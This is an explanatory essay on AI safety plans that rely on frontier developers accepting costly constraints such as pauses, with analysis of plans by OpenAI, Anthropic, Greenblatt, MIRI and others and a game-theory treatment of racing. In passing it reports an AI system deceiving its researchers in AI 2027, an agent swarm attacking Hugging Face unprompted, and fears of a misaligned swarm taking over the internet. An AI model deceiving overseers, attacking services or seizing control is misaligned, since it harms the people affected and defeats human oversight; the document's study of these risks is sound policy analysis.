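# Plans that assume AI developers will accept costly constraints

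## What the assumption is and what counts as a costly constraint

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Executives at some of these companies and many outside researchers believe that more capable models could cause a catastrophe if people misuse them or lose control of them. Researchers, campaign groups and company heads have therefore published plans for managing the arrival of very capable AI safely. Many of these plans depend on the companies doing something that would hurt their business.

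The assumption is that AI developers will accept constraints that are costly to them. For example, a plan might have the leading company pause until tests show that its new model is safe. The plan makes this assumption if it covers the design of the tests, the body that runs them and the publication of the results, but gives no reason why the company would stop. During the pause, the company's rivals would go on training, some of its customers would leave, and it would still have to pay for its data centres.

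A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. California's frontier AI law, *SB 53* (2025), uses a computing threshold because courts need a line they can apply. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and it puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can pass the computing threshold and still trail the leaders, which matters for any plan that depends on restraint by the leaders.

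A plan is a published account of how the arrival of very capable AI could go well, including the steps that lead there. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, uses the term "theory of victory" for an endgame (a lasting state in which the risk of existential catastrophe from AI is negligible) combined with a strategy for reaching it. The group wants a strategy to be plausible and to prescribe action. It gives convincing all the major AI companies to stop at once and voluntarily as an example of an implausible strategy.

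Getting lucky, say because an unforeseen technical barrier halts progress, is its example of a strategy that prescribes no action. The plan with the unexplained pause resembles both. A reader may find it plausible enough because only one company has to stop, but it relies on somebody else deciding to pause and includes no action to bring that about.

Every plan has enabling conditions, which are things that must be true for the plan to work but that the plan does not bring about. For example, a plan built on safety tests needs tests that detect danger, and a plan built on a treaty needs governments that are able to negotiate one. Developers' restraint is an enabling condition when a plan relies on it but includes nothing that would produce it.

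A costly constraint is a limit that makes a developer act in a way that is worse for its revenue, lead or secrecy than what it would otherwise have done. The definition names these particular losses because, if "cost" meant overall harm to what a company cares about, no voluntary act could be costly. A company that pauses by choice has presumably judged the pause better overall than the alternative.

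### Pausing, sharing and deferring

Pausing covers stopping a training run, holding back a release or dropping a line of research. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would have all frontier developers pause certain research and development once tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A developer that pauses loses revenue and some of its lead over rivals. Both losses can be large even for a short pause, as figures from Anthropic's planned sale of shares suggest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's registration statement to the US securities regulator, Mowshowitz (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 45 per cent over three months, and counts that as a poor quarter. He also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI.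 A company that believes this will fear losing its lead more than losing sales. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, brings smaller losses of the same kinds.

Sharing covers publishing test results, reporting accidents, warning rivals of a newly found danger and letting outside assessors in. It requires a developer to give up some secrecy and exposes it to legal risk. The California Legislature evidently had both in mind. Its law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but exempts those reports from public-records requests and lets developers black out trade secrets in the documents they publish. Companies are worried about the legal risk. Anthropic warned investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of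 risks*. If a company records what it knew about a fault, and when, that record may be used against it in court.

Deferring means letting a public authority decide whether, when or how the company may train or release a model. This counts as a costly constraint because the authority can then impose the losses in revenue, lead and secrecy. The company can't know in advance how large those losses will be, since the authority may later order a year's delay or nothing at all. Supporting a statute whose duties are fixed and known is therefore a much smaller concession than agreeing to obey an agency's future orders.

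A developer can grant one of these and refuse the others. For example, an outside assessor who works in the developer's offices may learn that a model is dangerous but have no power to stop the developer from selling it.

### Willing alone, willing together, willing under law

The companies' position resembles that of the ice hockey players in a puzzle posed by the economist Thomas Schelling. As a column in the Taipei Times (2005) retells it, players left to themselves skate without helmets, yet in secret ballots they almost always favour a rule that makes helmets compulsory. EconPort, an economics teaching site, quotes a player who thinks it foolish to go without a helmet, does it because the others do, and says of a league rule that "nobody would mind". A player can therefore care about head injuries and vote for the rule, yet still skate without a helmet until the rule is in force.

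Unilateral restraint means accepting a constraint whatever rivals do. Conditional restraint means accepting it only if rivals do too. Compelled restraint means obeying it because law or another outside power enforces it. The campaign group PauseAI says in its *Theory of Change* that it expects no single company or country to pause, so it works for an international treaty. This is consistent because PauseAI thinks unilateral restraint is unlikely and is seeking compelled restraint instead.

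Much of the apparent evidence that AI developers would slow down shows only that they would do so if others did too. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That call is some reason to think the company would join a coordinated pause, but not that it would pause alone. A few months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators (outside assessors working inside the company with access close to an employee's) whatever its rivals did. But it made common limits on the rate of progress depend on coordination among companies in democratic countries, and a third step depend on governments worldwide. Mowshowitz found the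 same division in Anthropic's share filing, where the company would host the evaluators regardless but the other measures depend on the whole industry acting.

The letter that staff at several AI companies signed in July 2026 is weaker evidence still. The signatories were employees, who do not decide what their companies do. They also asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need, rather than asking any company to slow down at that point (Fortune, 2026).

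A company that is willing to pause unilaterally is probably also willing to pause if its rivals do, because it would lose less of its lead if they paused too. But it might still fight a law that let a regulator decide when it must pause. Compliance with such a law is also weak evidence of goodwill, since a company may comply only because the fine would exceed what it would save by breaking the law. The problem with conditional willingness is that the company chooses the condition. If it will pause only once every competitor in every country has provably paused, it may never have to pause.

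All of this concerns what companies say they would do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses "commitment" only for cases where an actor has made it impossible or costly for itself to back out. By that standard, a published intention is a commitment only to the extent that the company would lose something by dropping it. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they manage the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report adds that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law.

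### Willing but unable

A board may want to pause but be unable to. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to shut the company down, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft would resist and might well replace him with someone who preferred to keep the money coming in. This prediction is untested, but it raises the right questions about any company: who could order a pause, and who could remove that person?

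Part of the answer for Anthropic is in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It describes a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The duty to balance interests allows directors to choose a pause but does not require it. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, the trust's majority is also less secure than it looks.

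Money also limits a developer's ability to accept a constraint, but it doesn't rule out a pause. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for rented computing capacity once all of it is in place, according to the filing as reported in the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Mowshowitz gives the company's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. At that level, this one contract would take more than half of revenue, even if Anthropic stopped training models. Totals for all its computing contracts range from $475 billion over a decade, most of it noncancelable, in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, to roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's account. But he also reports that Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, enough to pay the SpaceXAI bill for about three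 and a half years, and a company that stops training can still sell its existing models. On these figures, Anthropic could afford a pause of some months, though it would be paying for a great deal of capacity that it couldn't use as planned.

The law can also prevent developers from accepting constraints. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination between companies "legally challenging" and says they will need government support, so developers that all wanted to slow down together might not be free to agree to it. Outsiders can't tell whether a company is unwilling to accept a constraint or unable to, but the two problems need different remedies because persuasion can't release a board from a contract.

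### The test for cost

We can tell whether a constraint was costly to a developer by comparing what the developer did with what it would have done anyway. The idea comes from the study of treaties. Some scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their agreements without much enforcement, and concluded that enforcement hardly matters. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) answers them with a story about a school board member who finds no more wrong notes at concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and decides that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier music. States also choose their treaties, so a good record of compliance may show only that they agreed to do what they already intended. The paper therefore measures the "depth" of a treaty by how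 far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

A developer's record of kept promises needs the same correction. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without the promise, so that has to be estimated. Downs and colleagues suggest using conditions at the time of signing or the trend before it, and admit that both are crude. For an AI company, better clues might be its earlier release schedule, its chip deliveries, and what its rivals did in the same months.

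For example, a developer might announce that it will delay training its next model by three months for safety, when the chips it needs won't arrive for three months anyway. This delay isn't a costly constraint, because the developer couldn't have trained the model sooner. If the chips were arriving in one month, the other two months of delay would count as one.

Another developer pays an outside firm to test whether criminals can misuse its model. It would have bought the test anyway, because its banking customers will not sign without the report. If it goes on to test for a danger that no customer has asked about, and holds the model back when the result is bad, the extra testing and the delay are costs. Developers would do plenty of real safety work anyway for commercial reasons. Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that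 Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage its own business. A company in that position has commercial reasons to prevent accidents.

Suppose a developer supports a law requiring every company to keep a large safety staff. The developer already has one, but its smaller rivals do not. The law would change little about what the developer does and may well widen its lead. The developer's support might be sincere, and the law might be a good one, but that support is poor evidence that the developer would accept a law that hurt it.

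The hardest case is a pause in training while research continues. A developer halts its largest training run for two months, but its researchers keep improving their methods in smaller experiments, and the idle chips serve paying customers. When training resumes, the better methods make up five of the eight lost weeks. The developer has lost three weeks of its lead, and the chips' earnings offset some of that loss. An announcement that gave only the length of the pause would considerably overstate the sacrifice.

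The test is whether an act shows that a company is willing to bear a loss, not whether the act does good. A safety evaluation that customers insist on may still catch a dangerous fault, and a three-month delay forced by a chip shortage still gives researchers more time.

### Finding the assumption in a plan

Anyone can check a plan for the assumption with a pencil.

1. List the steps, including those that the planner mentions only in passing.
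2. Beside each step, write who must act. "The industry" and "the world" are not answers; a company, a board, an agency or a legislature is.
3. Where the actor is a developer, estimate what the step costs it in revenue, lead, secrecy or freedom of decision, compared with what it would have done anyway.
4. Look for whatever in the plan makes the developer pay that cost, such as a penalty, a contract, or a matching pause by rivals that each side can verify.

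In the plan from the beginning, the actor is the leading company, the cost is months of revenue and perhaps its lead, and the fourth line is blank. If the planner writes "the company cares about safety" there, the plan assumes unilateral restraint. If the planner writes "its rivals will stop too", the restraint is conditional, and the planner must run the same check on each rival. If the planner writes "the law will require it", the plan depends on whether the legislature will pass the bill and whether the developers will lobby against it.

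## Where published plans depend on developers' restraint

OpenAI's *Charter* (2018) is an early plan of this kind. The company aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It feared that the final stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

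Under its promise to yield to a close and careful rival, OpenAI would give up its chance of leading and probably much of its future revenue, while the rival would not have to promise anything in return. The plan therefore depends on unilateral restraint, as OpenAI openly stated. But OpenAI left itself to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it gave no reason why its directors would decide against their own company. The promise also doesn't cover a race against a careless rival.

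Eight years later, OpenAI's leaders were putting more weight on competition. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that AI developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while working together on common standards. They don't mention the Charter's promise. Competing is compatible with that promise as long as OpenAI judges that no rival meets the Charter's condition.

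### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specified measure, such as a pause, once a model reaches a specified capability. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, made the case for them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). One of his examples is a model that could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model must have safeguards that stop users from getting this help and prevent theft of the model. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays until they are.

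As a plan for the whole industry, this starts with developers agreeing on which capabilities would be dangerous, testing for them regularly, and preparing safeguards before they need them. Other companies then copy the practice, and governments may later write it into law. The plan is appealing largely because people can accept the same promise even if they disagree about how soon the danger will come. Those who expect dangerous capabilities next year get a way to slow development, and those who doubt that models will ever reach them lose little by signing.

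A developer that signs an if-then commitment spends very little at first beyond the cost of the tests. The large expense comes later, when a model has just gained a valuable capability, the safeguards aren't ready, and the developer has to delay. Rivals may be close to the same capability by then. A company can therefore keep its commitments for years without showing that it would accept a costly delay.

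At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set. Each company made this promise for itself, so it appears to call for unilateral restraint. A company may instead make its restraint conditional by writing a competitor clause into its policy, so that its duties depend on what rivals do. Karnofsky is open about the possible delay and hoped that voluntary practice would inform regulation, but until regulation arrives, the plan relies on each company choosing to delay when delay would hurt it most.

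### Plans that treat willingness as a variable

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, is a forecast written as a story with two endings. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the field, find evidence that their newest AI system is deceiving them. A committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is only months behind.

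In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to restrict the system. OpenBrain later shuts it down, goes back to an older model, and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. The US government also moves much of the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, which helps the company slow down without losing its lead.

OpenBrain gives up its best system and months of progress. No rival has agreed to slow down with it, so its restraint is close to unilateral, though officials sit on the committee that orders it. The trailing companies make their sacrifices under compulsion. Nothing earlier in the story explains the committee's vote to slow down, because the same events lead to the other ending, in which it votes to carry on and AI systems eventually kill humanity. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thus make the outcome depend on one decision. They present the story as a prediction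 and do not recommend the slowdown ending as a policy.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes the same dependence explicit in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Greenblatt sorts the plans by how much will there is to do something about it:

- Plan A is for a world with enough will for a strong international agreement, which removes most of the pressure to race and allows a slowdown of perhaps ten years.
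- Under Plan B there is no such agreement, but the US government treats lead time for American companies as one of its top security priorities. This makes one to three years available for safety work.
- Plan C has no serious help from government. The leading company is two to nine months ahead of less careful rivals and is willing to spend much of that lead on safety.
- Under Plan D the leading company is not willing to do so, and perhaps ten to thirty concerned employees do what they can with the resources they are allowed.

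Under Plan A, governments would compel developers to accept the constraint. Plan B could work by compulsion or by giving American companies enough protection from rivals that they agree to slow down. Plan C requires unilateral restraint, but only up to the size of the company's lead. Greenblatt adds that the company must function well enough to use the lead sensibly, and he allows that a willing company may be unable to do so. Plan D requires very little of the company, which only has to let some staff and computing time go to safety.

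Greenblatt considers Plan D's situation much more likely than Plan A's. He deserves particular credit for asking what would be worth doing at each level of willingness, including the level at which the company will give up almost nothing, rather than building a plan on one assumed level.

### Relying on compulsion

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI, wants a plan that works without developers' goodwill. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would cap how much computation anyone may use to train a model and ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Because the members would not trust one another, they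 would track AI chips and check how the chips' owners use them.

Developers would give up a great deal under this agreement. They could keep selling existing, safe applications, but they could not train more capable models until it was safe to do so, which might take many years. The plan explains why a company would stop, since the agreement would compel it to.

The plan from Scher and colleagues depends on governments' willingness to act, much as the Charter's depends on developers' restraint. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Developers still matter indirectly, since they can lobby for or against the agreement.

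### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 groups its steps by who has to agree to them. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He argues that the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and they used that time for alignment research.

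Embedded evaluators come first in the plan because nobody could otherwise verify a promise to slow down. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. A company that hosts them gives up some secrecy, but it doesn't have to slow down. Anthropic accepted this step unilaterally, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other frontier companies. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Altman said that OpenAI would match the step. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied only that "Dario is right", without committing xAI to do the same.

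Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them. He concludes that we cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain its own excesses. His objection is sound for evaluators a company admits voluntarily. They can establish that the company has broken a promise, but someone else must impose consequences for breaking it.

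The slowdown would come through coordination among companies in democratic countries, which would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", since rivals would slow down together and the leader would keep most of its lead. The companies would still lose some of the revenue that better models would have brought in sooner. This restraint is conditional, and Anthropic told investors in its share filing that the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as Mowshowitz quotes it in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic did later delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

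Amodei doesn't expect every company to agree. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". His plan therefore includes compelled restraint, which partly answers Karpf. Amodei had outlined such a law in an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, using aircraft regulation as his example. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power, and government could block the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks. But a power to block releases would not by itself limit how fast a company trains models for its own use, and Amodei now worries most about AI's role in building better AI.

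The American Conservative argues instead that these measures would create a cartel and that the burden would fall on new companies without the money to comply. That is plausible for testing and auditing, which cost a small company a larger share of its budget. It is less convincing for a limit on the rate of frontier progress, which restricts the most advanced companies first.

Amodei's last step is for the United States and other democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as possible. The burden would fall on developers everywhere, but governments would have to negotiate the terms and verify compliance. Amodei acknowledges that some steps may be much harder to achieve than others.

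### Pachocki's shared limits

Two months later, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure for setting such limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity. The measure comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text and code.

To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model did not see in training and records the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the log-perplexity is

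L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, L would be 0.69 and the perplexity would be 2. Better predictions lower both numbers, so a limit on capability is a minimum score.

OpenAI's published scores for its own models run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, through 0.91 for GPT-4, to about 0.76 for a model that began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki argues that even modest gains like this have repeatedly brought abilities that nobody foresaw. He expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but does not know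 what they will be. A limit on prediction would also hold back capabilities that no one has thought to test for.

Pachocki wants frontier developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His example of sufficient progress is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits would follow. He thinks this is urgent because AI could produce rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring would keep up.

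#### Why the companies' scores are hard to compare

Developers split text into tokens in different ways, which changes a model's loss per token. Suppose that two companies' models each have a total loss of 200 on the same 1,000-byte passage. One company's system divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, so the first model's loss per token is 0.80 and the second's is 1.00. A rule to stop when this figure falls below 0.85 would apply to the first company but not the second. Dividing the loss by the number of bytes would give both models the same score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, has suggested reporting a score of that kind, called bits per byte.

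Scores also depend on the test text. OpenAI's come from a fixed sample of its own computer code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Other companies can't normally use that sample, and a company that trains its models on more code may do better on it for that reason alone. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the sample and reported a score of 0.819. The two companies split text into tokens in the same way, so their scores are directly comparable, but Suleyman called the access a special case.

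Even a perfectly comparable score would leave out much of what makes a model capable, because developers train models further after pretraining to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, as Mint's *Explained* reports, and he would use other measurements alongside perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same score in OpenAI's own figures, though the models came out almost three years apart.

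A limit on perplexity would hold a developer back less if its models could keep improving at the same perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models whose trained parameters are public. Using a score that combines many benchmarks, he estimated that models with the same perplexity gained 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if companies facing a limit put more effort into later training. He also points out that a developer might deliberately make its model's perplexity look worse. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

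#### What OpenAI has offered and what it asks of others

OpenAI published the scores unilaterally. Pachocki admits that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Mowshowitz accepts that the company made a real sacrifice. But Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the scores can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. Outsiders don't know how much rivals learned from the scores, so they can't tell how much OpenAI gave up, though it was certainly less than a developer would give up by halting pretraining at an agreed limit.

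Every developer that reached the limit would bear that larger cost, and Pachocki asks them to accept it together. The restraint therefore depends on an agreement that would have to include Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. It also relays a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone for going further, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, adds that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit would be set or when it would start. Developers therefore can't yet work out the cost they would be accepting.

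### Altman and Brockman's two principles

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and Brockman adopted his measure and proposed two principles for common standards. One is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

The other principle could burden developers more. Altman and Brockman want to limit how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. Pachocki's limit lifts when monitoring reaches its milestone, but this one could still constrain developers after they had solved the technical safety problems. Altman and Brockman would relax it as confidence in safety measures and people's own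 abilities grew.

Altman and Brockman say they want shared standards because a company that is more cautious than its rivals puts itself at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies meet comparable standards. It cites its September pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Altman and Brockman thus offer an example of unilateral restraint while arguing for a conditional arrangement. According to Stanciuc, Altman had earlier said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. A company could hold both views if it meant to keep some precautions whatever its rivals did and adopt the more expensive ones only if they did too, but Altman and Brockman don't say which precautions belong in which group.

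The essay ends with the much stronger statement that OpenAI would rather not build superintelligence if building it meant losing human control over the future. Altman and Brockman want every frontier developer to commit to the same. Taken literally, this is a promise of unilateral restraint with no limit on what OpenAI would give up. But they name no event that would oblige OpenAI to stop.

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules. It leaves "society" to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but society cannot order a company to stop. Altman acknowledged that the proposal is at an early stage, calling it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in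 a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### The willingness each plan needs

The last column of the table records whether the planners openly say that their plan needs this willingness.

| Plan | Who pays | Kind of willingness needed | Stated or unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI, by giving up the race to help a rival | Unilateral | Stated, but OpenAI judges when the promise applies |
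| If-then commitments | Any developer whose safeguards are late | Unilateral, or conditional where a policy has a competitor clause; compelled if it becomes law | Partly stated: the delay is explicit, the reason to accept it is not |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | The leading company and its American rivals | Close to unilateral for the leader, compelled for the rivals | Stated, through two endings that turn on one vote |
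| Greenblatt's Plan A | All frontier developers | Compelled under an international agreement | Stated |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | American developers | Conditional or compelled, with strong US government support | Stated |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | The leading company, up to the size of its lead | Unilateral | Stated |
| Greenblatt's Plan D | The leading company, in a little staff and computing time | Unilateral, but very little of it | Stated |
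| MIRI's international agreement | All frontier developers | Compelled | Stated, including the lack of political will |
| Amodei: embedded evaluators | Anthropic, and any company that follows | Unilateral for Anthropic; compelled for others if governments act | Stated |
| Amodei: democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democratic countries | Conditional, with regulation for the unwilling | Stated |
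| Amodei: global coordination | Frontier developers worldwide | Compelled, if governments can agree | Partly stated: he names the governments that must agree, and doubts how far they can |
| Pachocki: shared capability limits | Developers that reach a limit | Conditional; publishing OpenAI's scores was unilateral | Partly stated: the limits are common, but no one is named to verify them |
| OpenAI: Altman and Brockman's principles | Developers that reach a threshold | Conditional | Partly stated: they explain the need for shared standards but name no threshold, enforcer or penalty |

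## Why a developer that wants safety may still refuse to slow down

A developer that wants a slower, safer industry may still refuse to slow down because it expects its rivals to leave it behind, or because it believes the world is safer while it leads. A planner needs to know which belief is behind the refusal, because rivals' promises to slow down would reassure a developer that fears being left behind but would not persuade one that thinks it should lead.

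### A game for two companies

Suppose two companies each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to one company, counting everything it cares about, including money, influence and the danger of a catastrophe. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | 4 | 0 |
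| **Company races** | 3 | 2 |

A developer that wants safety might most prefer that both it and its rival hold back, even if that meant giving up a clear lead. But if it holds back alone, it falls behind and its rival creates the danger anyway.

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The company can expect

- 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p from holding back, and
- 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing.

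Holding back is better only if 4p is more than 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. A company that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If its rival reasons the same way, both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. Economists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt, because each side would cooperate if it were sure enough that the other would too.

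If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any probability p. Even a company that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it. Something else, such as a penalty for racing, has to change the payoffs.

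Even in the assurance game, restraint is much harder to sustain with more rivals. Suppose the company has four, and any one of them can undo the benefit of restraint by racing. If they decide independently and each holds back with probability q, the company needs q⁴ to be above 2/3, so each rival must be about 90 per cent reliable. If each is only 85 per cent reliable, all four will hold back just 52 per cent of the time. Each rival can be less reliable if all four are subject to the same law or inspectors, because their decisions then tend to match.

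A developer considering a pause needs to worry only about projects that could catch up during it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A programme that is years behind can't catch up in a few months, but it could in ten years.

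Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, described the problem in similar terms in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They named five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate. One of them, trust, raises p. The other four each change one payoff, and in the assurance game above, a one-point change in any of these payoffs lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

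| Factor | What it means | Change in the assurance game | Chance of rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Companies expect each other to cooperate | p rises | 2/3, as before |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint brings larger gains | 4 becomes 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Holding back alone costs less | 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Racing alone brings smaller gains | 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
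| Shared downside | Racing together does more harm to both | 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

Much of this depends on the value of being first, which Askell and colleagues treated with caution. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and wait for clearer regulation, and in some industries these benefits outweigh the leader's. AI development may also have no end point, in which case companies compete to stay ahead for as long as they are in business. To study a bad case, Askell and colleagues assumed that companies care only about profit, though they thought this implausible. They also warned that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

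### Which game the companies are in

The two games differ in whether a company would rather race alone or have everyone hold back. That preference depends on how large the prize for leading is, how long a lead lasts, how much a company endangers itself by racing alone, and how soon its rivals would notice and start racing again. It may also depend on what the companies are asked to do. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That seems roughly right, since a company may gain a great deal if it keeps training while its rivals pause, but gains little from skipping a safety test that the others all run.

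People close to the industry disagree about whether AI companies are trapped in a race. In August 2026 the policy analyst Samuel Hammond wrote that the leading US companies "feel locked into a prisoners dilemma". Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denied that they were in one. He argued that the danger was already so great that capabilities research was irrational for anyone at a frontier company, and that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop. Mowshowitz, who quotes both men in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, did not yet agree with Irving but was much less confident in his disagreement than he had been two weeks earlier.

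The disagreement matters because rivals can often see a company stop. In the assurance game, a rival that sees this gets 4 by stopping as well and 3 by racing on, so it stops. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5 by racing on, so it does, and takes the lead from the company that stopped. Irving's advice is therefore good if rivals are as worried as he is, and he said that it depends on how dangerous the situation is.

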